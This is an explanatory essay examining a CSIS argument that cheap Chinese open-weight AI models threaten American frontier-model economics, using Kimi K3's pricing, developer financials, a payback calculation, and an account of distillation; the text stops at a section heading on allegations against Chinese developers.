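# The CSIS argument that cheap Chinese open-weight AI models threaten the US frontier-model strategy

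## What CSIS argued and the background to it

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Lauryn Williams's commentary *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* on 14 September 2026. The best-known American developers of artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on their own servers and charge customers for access. Chinese developers mostly publish models that anyone can download, and they often charge much less for access to hosted versions. Williams's central claim is that American leadership built on the most capable models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

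According to the summary under the title, the United States "hedged it bets on AI leadership driven by frontier models" (the misprint is in the original). The next sentence reads, "This bet could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative." The intended meaning is almost certainly that the United States staked its lead on frontier models. Hedging would mean also backing a second outcome to offset a possible loss, and a country that had done this, with strong downloadable models of its own in reserve, would have less to worry about. The summary doesn't use the word "closed"; readers have to infer it from the contrast with "open". The full text of the commentary was unavailable, so only its title and these two sentences count below as the position of CSIS.

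### Weights, tokens and the meaning of "open"

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes training as an algorithm adjusting billions or trillions of numerical dials until the system can predict text. Those dials are the model's weights, or parameters, and they encode much of what it has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets their own software send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run and modify the model under the terms of its licence.

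A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, whether open or closed. The CSIS summary contrasts "frontier" with "open", which was fair shorthand when nearly all the strongest models were closed and American, but the two categories have since begun to overlap. American companies also publish open-weight models, although OpenAI and Google offer their most capable systems only through controlled services. In late September, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

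Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Each answer uses computing time, which sellers meter in tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. Sellers usually quote prices in dollars per million tokens and charge less for the input a customer sends than for the output the model generates.

Comparing token prices can be misleading, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives July 2026 prices per million tokens of $3 for input and $15 for output for Kimi K3, and $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, a hypothetical job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.90 on Kimi K3 and $1.60 on GPT-5.6 Sol, a discount of 44 percent. If Kimi K3 needed twice as much output to reach the same answer, the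 job would cost $1.20 and the discount would shrink to 25 percent.

An open-weight model may be free to download, but running it requires hardware. Some models are small enough for a personal device, but Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and its developer recommends running it on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, says a service also needs software that prompts the model and handles its failures, connections to tools and search systems, and contractual commitments on matters such as security and uptime. None of these come with the published weights. Taboga expects only a small, though important, subset of AI buyers to be able to turn the weights into a working service. The rest pay a hosting company or the developer, much as they would pay for a closed model.

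James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people often confuse open-weight models with open-source ones. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it works and change it, although researchers disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. Developers can release an open-weight model without disclosing its training data or development history.

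The licence may also restrict commercial use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause in Kimi K3's licence that applies to businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with the developer before using the model commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost all the cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

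### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and describes it as the first open model in its size class. The model contains 896 sub-networks, known as experts, and selects only 16 of them for each token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs far less computation than its total size suggests.

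Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, which means writing the parts of a website or app that users see. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* presented the result as a sign that the US had lost its advantage.

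That reading goes further than the evidence. K3 was a frontier model by any reasonable definition, but Moonshot conceded that its overall performance trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported "a noticeable gap in user experience". K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. In Moonshot's own results, K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 67.5 against 70.0 and 73.0.

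K3's price was less remarkable than its performance. Taboga compared K3 with contemporary models by token price and by the cost of running the full Artificial Analysis test suite, a cost that also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Access | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 10.00 | 50.00 | $5,631 |
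| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 5.00 | 25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 5.00 | 30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 3.00 | 15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 1.40 | 4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 2.00 | 6.00 | $640 |

K3 cost 57 percent less to test than Fable 5 but only 29 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It generated about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six. The cheapest model in the table is a closed American one. Taboga concludes that K3 was a near-frontier model with a near-frontier price.

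By contrast, DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open-weight model that shook markets in January 2025, cost $0.55 and $2.19 per million tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1-preview cost $15 and $60. R1's permissive licence also let any company host it, so the cost of renting chips limited what users paid. K3's release did not bring this kind of price competition at first. Seven providers were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights appeared, but Willison found that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did. The licence may explain that, or the expense of running so large a model.

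Investors also reacted differently to the two releases. Taboga measured share prices from 15 to 17 July 2026 and found that the chipmaker Nvidia fell 4.6 percent, compared with 17 percent in the days after R1. K3's Chinese rivals fell the most, with Zhipu AI down 35 percent and MiniMax down 17 percent. Other news, including company earnings and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also moved markets on those days, so these figures don't measure K3's effect alone. They are consistent with Taboga's interpretation that investors saw a new supplier charging existing prices, which most directly threatened other companies that sold little besides near-frontier models.

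Demand exceeded what Moonshot could serve, and three days after the launch the company stopped accepting new subscriptions. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights helps with this problem because outside hosts can run the model on their own computers. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. It released the weights on 27 July, as promised.

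By then K3 had become a political matter. On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for open-source development in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American ones. Moonshot denied the accusation. Williams's commentary appeared seven weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights.

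### The argument as a set of premises

In its two sentences, CSIS states a conclusion and hints at some of the reasons for it. The supporting argument below is a reconstruction that draws on similar cases other people made in 2026, so its details may not reflect CSIS's views.

1. American leadership in AI relies on income from frontier models, which helps pay for the next generation of them.
2. Chinese open-weight models are much cheaper to use.
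3. They are good enough for most of the work that customers want done.
4. Users are moving to them.
5. Widespread use of a country's models gives that country power.
6. The American strategy is therefore at risk, even if American models remain the most capable.

The claims about price and about users moving correspond fairly directly to the words "cheaper" and "losing ground" in the CSIS summary. The summary refers to leadership "driven by frontier models" but does not mention income, so the reconstruction adds the financial link. It also adds the claims that the cheaper models are good enough and that use confers power. The conclusion depends on both of these claims, because a cheaper product would pose little threat if it failed at the job or if its popularity brought its country nothing.

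K3 is good evidence that a Chinese open-weight model can come close to the best closed ones, but weak evidence that such models are much cheaper. GLM-5.2 is much stronger evidence of the price difference, since it cost less than a third as much as K3 to test, but its scores were lower. An argument that combines K3's quality with GLM-5.2's price describes a model that did not exist in July 2026.

In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an unnamed AI investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95 percent of business queries. In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan says Chinese models have "something like 90% of the capabilities" of American ones.

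These are informed impressions of different things. A model with 90 percent of another's ability may not be able to do 90 percent of its work, because small differences compound on long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 60 percent of jobs, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes about 36 percent. Share of queries is also a poor guide to share of spending, because customers may pay most for the few hard queries.

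In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. It attributed their adoption to cost, customization and near-frontier performance. The effect on American developers' income depends largely on whether users are moving their spending away from American models or adding cheap models for work they would not otherwise have paid for. In a fast-growing market, American developers could lose share and still earn more each year.

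The idea that a country gains power from the use of its AI models has the widest support among commentators, who give different reasons for it. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, writes that Beijing, unlike Washington, sees that a country could dominate AI without having the strongest model, and so promotes wide international use of Chinese systems. *Two Loops* (2026), published in March by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gave an earlier official version of the case. It describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. The House committee is concerned about dependence. It compares Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked, and which then cost billions of dollars to remove.

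The comparison is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, whatever the developer or its government later decides. A supplier's leverage would have to come from something else, such as control over future versions or over the services most customers pay for.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the clearest account of the link between income and leadership in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He argues that strong open-weight models greatly reduce the profit margins available to closed developers. This leaves developers less profit to reinvest in new models and makes investors less willing to fund them, because the companies appear less valuable in the long run. Lambert thinks these effects will slow the development of the most powerful systems but won't keep OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies. He regards the slowdown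 as good for society on balance. One can therefore accept most of the financial argument and still doubt that it ends in the loss of American leadership.

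## How the American frontier strategy is meant to pay for itself

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop before it earns anything. OpenAI and Anthropic cover the cost through a cycle. Investors supply capital, which the developer spends largely on computing power ("compute"), renting it from cloud companies or buying chips. The developer uses the compute to train a model better than its rivals', sells access at a premium, and puts the proceeds towards training the next one. Success also makes it easier to raise more capital.

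In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described each AI model as a separate business. The essay *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* examines this idea. In Amodei's illustration, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the following year. By then the company is spending $1 billion on a second model, and a year later it spends $10 billion on a third. If each model earns back twice its training cost, and running costs are ignored, the company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third. Every model so far has been a good investment, yet the company's losses grow each year. A company heading for failure would have similar accounts, because the newest model always costs the most and hasn't yet earned back its training cost.

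*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result by counting compute instead of dollars. Suppose a developer has a gross margin of 50 percent, so half of what customers pay is left after the cost of serving them. If it uses half its compute to serve customers, their payments also cover the other half, which it uses for research and training. This works while the company stays the same size. But if it expects to need three times as much compute next year, and wants to use as much for research now as it will use to serve customers then, the research alone requires 1.5 times its current total compute. On this account, the losses come from rapid growth and would shrink if growth stopped.

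A cheap substitute breaks the cycle by reducing sales revenue. Some customers leave, and others stay but use the alternative to bargain for a discount. The developer has already paid for training and can't recover that money by selling less. Lambert argues that investors may then hold back from funding the next model. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* presents this as Chinese strategy, in which China, instead of racing American companies to the frontier, "removes the profit that makes reaching it worthwhile".

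Cheap substitutes put pressure on prices whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it. A cheap closed American model would have the same effect as a cheap open Chinese one, and the cheapest model in Taboga's July comparison was closed and American.

### A payback condition

Suppose that training a model costs C, that its lead over cheaper models earns the developer an extra profit of m per month, and that the lead lasts L months. The lead pays for itself only if

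m × L ≥ C

The extra profit m is what the developer earns, after paying for inference, beyond what it would have earned with a model no better than the cheap ones. Total revenue would overstate m because it includes sales the developer would have made anyway and the money spent on serving customers.

In an invented example, C is $3 billion and m is $400 million. A six-month lead earns the developer $2.4 billion, which is $600 million less than the training cost. A nine-month lead earns $3.6 billion, which is $600 million more than the training cost. The developer breaks even at seven and a half months.

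A competitor can reduce L by catching up sooner, or reduce m by forcing prices down while staying behind. In the nine-month example, the surplus disappears once m falls by one-sixth, to about $333 million. A model that never reaches the frontier could therefore still make frontier models unprofitable if enough customers see it as a real alternative.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as training gets more expensive. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* gives the example of a $10 billion model that open competitors match after six months. To recover its cost in that time, the model would have to earn an extra $1.67 billion a month, and Amodei's doubling would require even more.

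The formula is crude because it assumes that the lead is worth the same amount every month and then vanishes. If the extra profit in the invented example shrank steadily from $400 million a month to nothing over nine months, it would total only $1.8 billion, and the developer would lose money. The formula also leaves out the fact that customers often stay after a lead has gone. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on standard tests at six to twelve months but argues that the cost of switching lasts longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which corporate customers have built into the systems that check and release their software. These customers can't save money just by finding a cheaper model, because they would also have to rebuild and retest those systems. However, PitchBook names Meta and DeepSeek as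 the open-weight competition, so its argument wasn't tested against a model as strong as Kimi K3.

It is also hard to say what belongs in C. A developer's research budget pays for the final training run, but also for failed experiments and for methods it will reuse in later models. Charging the whole budget to one model makes that model look less profitable than it was, while counting only the final run makes it look more profitable.

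*Can AI companies become profitable?*, published in January 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether OpenAI's GPT-5 paid for itself. Epoch estimates that OpenAI made about $3 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its leading model. OpenAI had spent more than that on research and development in the four months before launch, so GPT-5 probably didn't pay for itself in that time. This is only a rough test. Gross profit overstates the value of having the leading model, since OpenAI would have earned some of it with a weaker one. Research spending probably overstates the cost of GPT-5, as Epoch notes, since some of the work would benefit GPT-6. Epoch adds that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a company raise money.

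Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is also American and closed, had arguably overtaken the base GPT-5 model within three months, according to Epoch. Six months before K3 appeared, American developers were already struggling to keep a lead long enough to profit from it.

### Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic as a whole covers its spending, but they can't apply the payback condition to its individual models because the company doesn't publish what each one costs and earns. The company-wide figures are in its S-1, the detailed prospectus it had to file with the American securities regulator to sell shares to the public for the first time in November 2026.

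Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This was about a twelvefold increase (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Most of this revenue came from customers paying for the tokens they used. However, quarter-on-quarter growth slowed sharply, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

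*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the cost of compute for the second quarter, and *Anthropic更新招股书* ("Anthropic updates its prospectus"; Lü Qian, 2026) gives it for the third. The table combines these figures with Nolan's.

| Anthropic | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
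| Cost of compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | about $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets larger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters and by about $5.4 billion between the second and third. Its revenue per dollar of compute was below 70 cents at the end of 2025 and roughly tripled by the middle of 2026, then lost part of that gain in the third quarter.

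The operating loss is weaker evidence of trouble than it appears because it includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of roughly $1.4 billion. The company blames the rest of the deterioration mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. Lü puts the added short-term cost at $5 billion. The adjusted margin looks better, but it leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business because most of it comes from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares.

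Moonshot released K3 in July, so this was also the first quarter in which Anthropic's customers could have switched to it. They spent far more with Anthropic than in the quarter before. These accounts don't fit the claim that China has removed the profit motive from American AI, although one quarter is a short time for large companies to change suppliers.

Anthropic reports that price reductions on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no such cuts, growth would have been about 52 percent instead of 47, so the cuts explain only about 5 points of the fall from 144 percent. The estimate leaves out customers who left or never came because another model was cheaper, and some of the usage may have existed only because prices fell. It also doesn't show which competitors, if any,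 Anthropic was responding to.

### The slowdown and the commitments

Analysts have suggested other causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to competitors' models. He says users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, and worried about how Fable retained their data, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth. Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, considers whether demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation, which could slow growth further.

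These explanations have different consequences for the CSIS argument. If customers preferred a better American model, the frontier strategy was working as intended, even though Anthropic was behind a competitor for a few months. Saturation would be more serious, because additional capability would no longer be bringing in much more money. Cheap models could contribute to saturation by taking routine work that might otherwise have gone to Anthropic, but neither writer offers evidence that this happened.

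How much the slowdown matters depends on Anthropic's spending commitments, which total about $895 billion according to the filing and are mostly for compute and infrastructure. Lü reports that about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026 and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. About $214 billion of the total carries conditions or termination rights that apply before the arrangements take effect, for instance if a partner fails to obtain financing.

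At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the first year. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $105 billion a year, not including salaries and other costs. Anthropic therefore needs substantial growth, but far less than another twelvefold rise.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue, less than it took in that quarter. By contrast, Tully calculates that 70 percent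 of the $630 billion in compute deals listed in the original filing can't be cancelled.

This mismatch, which the payback condition leaves out, seems the most plausible way for cheap models to cause serious harm. A company that could cut its compute spending whenever revenue fell would survive a price war with lower profits. But Anthropic has fixed much of its spending years in advance, and it warns investors in the S-1 that it may have to cut token prices. It is trying to reduce the risk by offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

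Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised another $81 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). In the first half of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used. The company could pay for a few bad quarters, or for a model that failed to earn back its cost, without immediately having to abandon the next model. But the money came from investors who expect the growth to continue, so it only postpones the test of whether the cycle works.

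### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI was in a weaker position by the end of the year. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Revenue had grown by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, and Forlini cites a projection that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash over the year. A source told Forlini that the company still has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

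Annualized revenue is a loose measure, because a company typically takes its income over a recent period, which may be a month or even a day, and projects it over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it makes the calculation. It says it is "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Both statements could be true even if the total was flat in October and November, since they cover different periods or only part of the business.

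The reported explanation is mainly the poor reception of GPT-6.2, along with competition. Forlini mentions Anthropic's success with business customers, Google's Neon model and Amazon's first open model, Ergo. Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December, too late to explain much of the stagnation. None of the competitors named is Chinese. Chinese models may still have had an effect, because a company whose customers send their simpler tasks elsewhere could see the same levelling off. But the direct evidence points to a disappointing product and several good American alternatives.

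### A national bet or a commercial one

CSIS attributes the bet on frontier models to the United States, but private investors supplied most of the money, and Chan, in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), attributes the bet to OpenAI and Anthropic. Who made the bet affects what would count as losing it. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, OpenAI's shareholders lose income but the United States keeps its lead. The national strategy would fail financially only if cheap models shrank the premium for American developers as a group.

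The federal government supported the commercial bet. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which Ropes & Gray's *Winning the Race* (2025) summarises as a programme for "global dominance" in AI. The plan makes more than 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House (2025) listed exports among the main policies in its announcement. Under the resulting AI exports programme, the government helps American companies sell allied countries complete packages of chips, models and applications.

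Restrictions on China were the other main part of the strategy. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that for most of a decade the United States tried to keep its technological lead by controlling access to what others would need to catch up. Its tools included export controls on advanced chips, limits on AI computing and investment screening. The article calls this approach coherent but increasingly out of date, and cites China's open-weight models as evidence of its limits. The USCC also found that Chinese developers had stayed close to the frontier despite serious compute shortages.

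That criticism is fair if the aim was to stop China from producing strong models. But the controls may have had some effect, since Chinese developers might have come even closer without them. Moonshot's halt to new K3 subscriptions shows that a compute shortage can limit sales even when a model is competitive, although outside hosts can make up part of the shortfall with chips that Moonshot couldn't buy.

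Most of these policies made the payback condition easier for the closed American developers to meet. Chip controls should lengthen their lead by slowing competitors, and the exports programme should increase what they earn from that lead by finding more customers. Building data centres faster should make compute cheaper. But the government didn't guarantee that any model would recover its cost, and it didn't tell developers to keep their weights private.

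The Action Plan also endorsed open models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the plan gave them their own section. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, the plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", and it argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. The administration had therefore recognised a version of the problem, and on paper had hedged against it, more than a year before CSIS published its commentary.

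In practice the hedge was small compared with the private money behind closed models, and by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued in August that the country needed both open-weight and closed models. These aims partly conflict, because a strong, cheap American open-weight model would give users an alternative to Chinese ones but also put pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on to pay for their next models.

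## Why Chinese open-weight models cost less

The size of the Chinese discount depends heavily on which two models one compares. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) lists August prices of $5.00 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 36-fold difference. In January, GPT-5.2 cost only four times as much as Kimi K2.5, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table uses the USCC's figures for the January pair and Taboga's for July. A blended price is an average that assumes three input tokens for every output token.

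| Date | American model | Chinese model | Price per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1-preview, $15.00 | DeepSeek R1, $0.55 | input | 27 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2, $4.81 | Kimi K2.5, $1.20 | blended | 4.0 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $11.25 | Kimi K3, $6.00 | blended | 1.9 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $11.25 | GLM-5.2, $2.15 | blended | 5.2 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5, $5.00 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.14 | input | 36 |

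V4 Flash is the cheaper of DeepSeek's two V4 models. In an opinion piece, the investor Minevich says V4-Pro costs about one-twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 for comparable benchmark performance, but doesn't name the benchmarks. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin estimates a price ratio of about one-tenth for the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year.

A seller can charge less if its model needs less computing, if it pays less for that computing, or if it accepts a thinner margin. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much a thinner margin could lower prices. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. If half of that spending went on serving customers and the rest on research, revenue was about 3.4 times the cost of serving. OpenAI's margin may differ, but if it were the same, GPT-5.5 sold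 at cost would still be about ten times as expensive as V4 Flash. So most of the 36-fold price difference probably comes from V4 Flash being cheaper to run.

### Models that need less computing

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K3, uses only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. A router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, so the experts don't correspond neatly to subjects such as law or chemistry.

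The computing needed to process a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model activates, with each requiring roughly two arithmetic operations. According to the USCC, Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token. It performs about 64 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size, which activates every parameter, would perform about 2 trillion. A MiniMax model activates 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters, and Alibaba's flagship Qwen model activates 22 billion of its 235 billion.

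Kimi K3 activates about 104 billion parameters, more than three times as many as K2. Its blended price is five times that of K2.5, an earlier model in the same family. The extra computing can explain much of that increase, but probably not all of it.

The design reduces computation but not memory use. The model may use any of the experts for the next token, so the host has to keep all of them in memory. A busy host can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of simultaneous requests, while a company running the model for a few employees pays for hardware that mostly sits idle.

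The engineering evidence for these savings is strong, but the savings don't explain much of the cost difference between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek popularised mixture-of-experts in large open models but didn't invent it, and the USCC describes the design as standard among leading frontier models. American developers presumably get similar savings, but they rarely publish their active parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell whose models use fewer.

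Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, attribute some of the cost difference to American export controls. They say DeepSeek had to get the most out of Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip than the H100 that American developers could buy. This plausibly explains why Chinese engineers worked so hard on efficiency, but they published much of what they learned, so American companies could copy it.

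Model size also affects price. The USCC cites a paper by Nvidia researchers who found that small language models cost 10 to 30 times less than frontier models and could handle most of the routine steps in larger automated jobs. A light model will therefore be much cheaper than a flagship, regardless of which country each comes from. A fairer test of the Chinese price advantage would compare V4 Flash with a light American model.

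### Competition among hosts

A permissive licence lets other companies host a developer's model. These hosts have no training costs to recover, and customers can switch between them without changing models, so prices should fall towards the cost of running the hardware. The developer can't charge much more than the hosts without losing customers.

R1 fitted this account, but K3 at first did not. Competition among hosts is therefore a good explanation for cheap access to smaller, freely licensed models, but not for K3.

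Developers inside China also compete with one another. Kotasthane and colleagues report that companies had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026, and describe a price war among heavily funded rivals. Xiaomi cut the price of access to its MiMo models by as much as 99 percent in May, according to Minevich. The USCC says Chinese customers are also less willing than others to pay for software.

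Spare capacity makes such price cuts easier. The USCC found that data centres in three Chinese regions that offer them cheap power were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. An owner of idle chips gains from any sale that covers the electricity and other running costs. Moonshot still ran short of computing power after K3's launch, possibly because an underused data centre in Gansu lacks the large clusters of linked chips that K3 needs.

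### What training costs, and DeepSeek's $294,000

Training costs affect prices indirectly. The developer has already spent the money by the time it sells a token, and other companies that host the model never paid for training. But a developer that trains cheaply can survive on a smaller margin, whereas the developer of an expensive frontier model has to recover its training costs before a rival catches up.

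R1 is the most famous example of cheap training. In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek disclosed that the model had cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so the total covers 147,000 chip-hours, or about twelve days on all 512 chips.

The figure covered only the last stage of training. DeepSeek started from V3, its existing general-purpose model, and taught it to reason step by step, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. Together, the two stages cost about $5.9 million by these figures, close to the "roughly $6 million" in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

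Even that total leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. It includes the chips' cost as if DeepSeek had rented them for only the hours it needed, but this kind of research requires a large cluster for much longer. American developers' total spending includes many of these items, so comparing it with $294,000 greatly exaggerates the difference.

The figure was also out of date by 2026. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around $200 million to train a frontier open-weight model that year, nearly 700 times the cost of R1's last training stage.

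They also quote Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, who says that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies. He says their models are 90 to 95 percent as capable and six to nine months behind. Lee has an interest in the comparison, but part of it is plausible, because a developer nine months behind already knows which methods worked and can skip many of the failed experiments.

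Openness also saves money. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that Chinese developers build on one another's published models, while closed American developers each pay to solve the same problems. The USCC gives the example of ByteDance, which made a popular video-captioning model by adapting one of Alibaba's. American companies can save money this way too. Graylin notes that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5.

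### How distillation works

Distillation also lets a developer avoid repeating someone else's work. The developer sends many tasks to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them token by token. If the answers include the reasoning behind them, the student learns the intermediate steps as well. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning.

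Distillation is cheap because the developer of the teacher model has already paid for the trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling its models, in violation of its terms of service.

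By a rough calculation, the data might cost little compared with training. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude over about three months to Alibaba. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, the July output price of Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba would have paid about $7.5 million, or about 4% of a $200 million training budget.

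The real cost was probably lower. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but a grey market supplies it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes intermediaries that open accounts in bulk and resell access for 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Some collect free sign-up credits or share one subscription among several users. Some also sell Chinese developers records of their customers' conversations with American models. A developer can then get data for distillation without running its own campaign.

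### The allegations against Chinese developers

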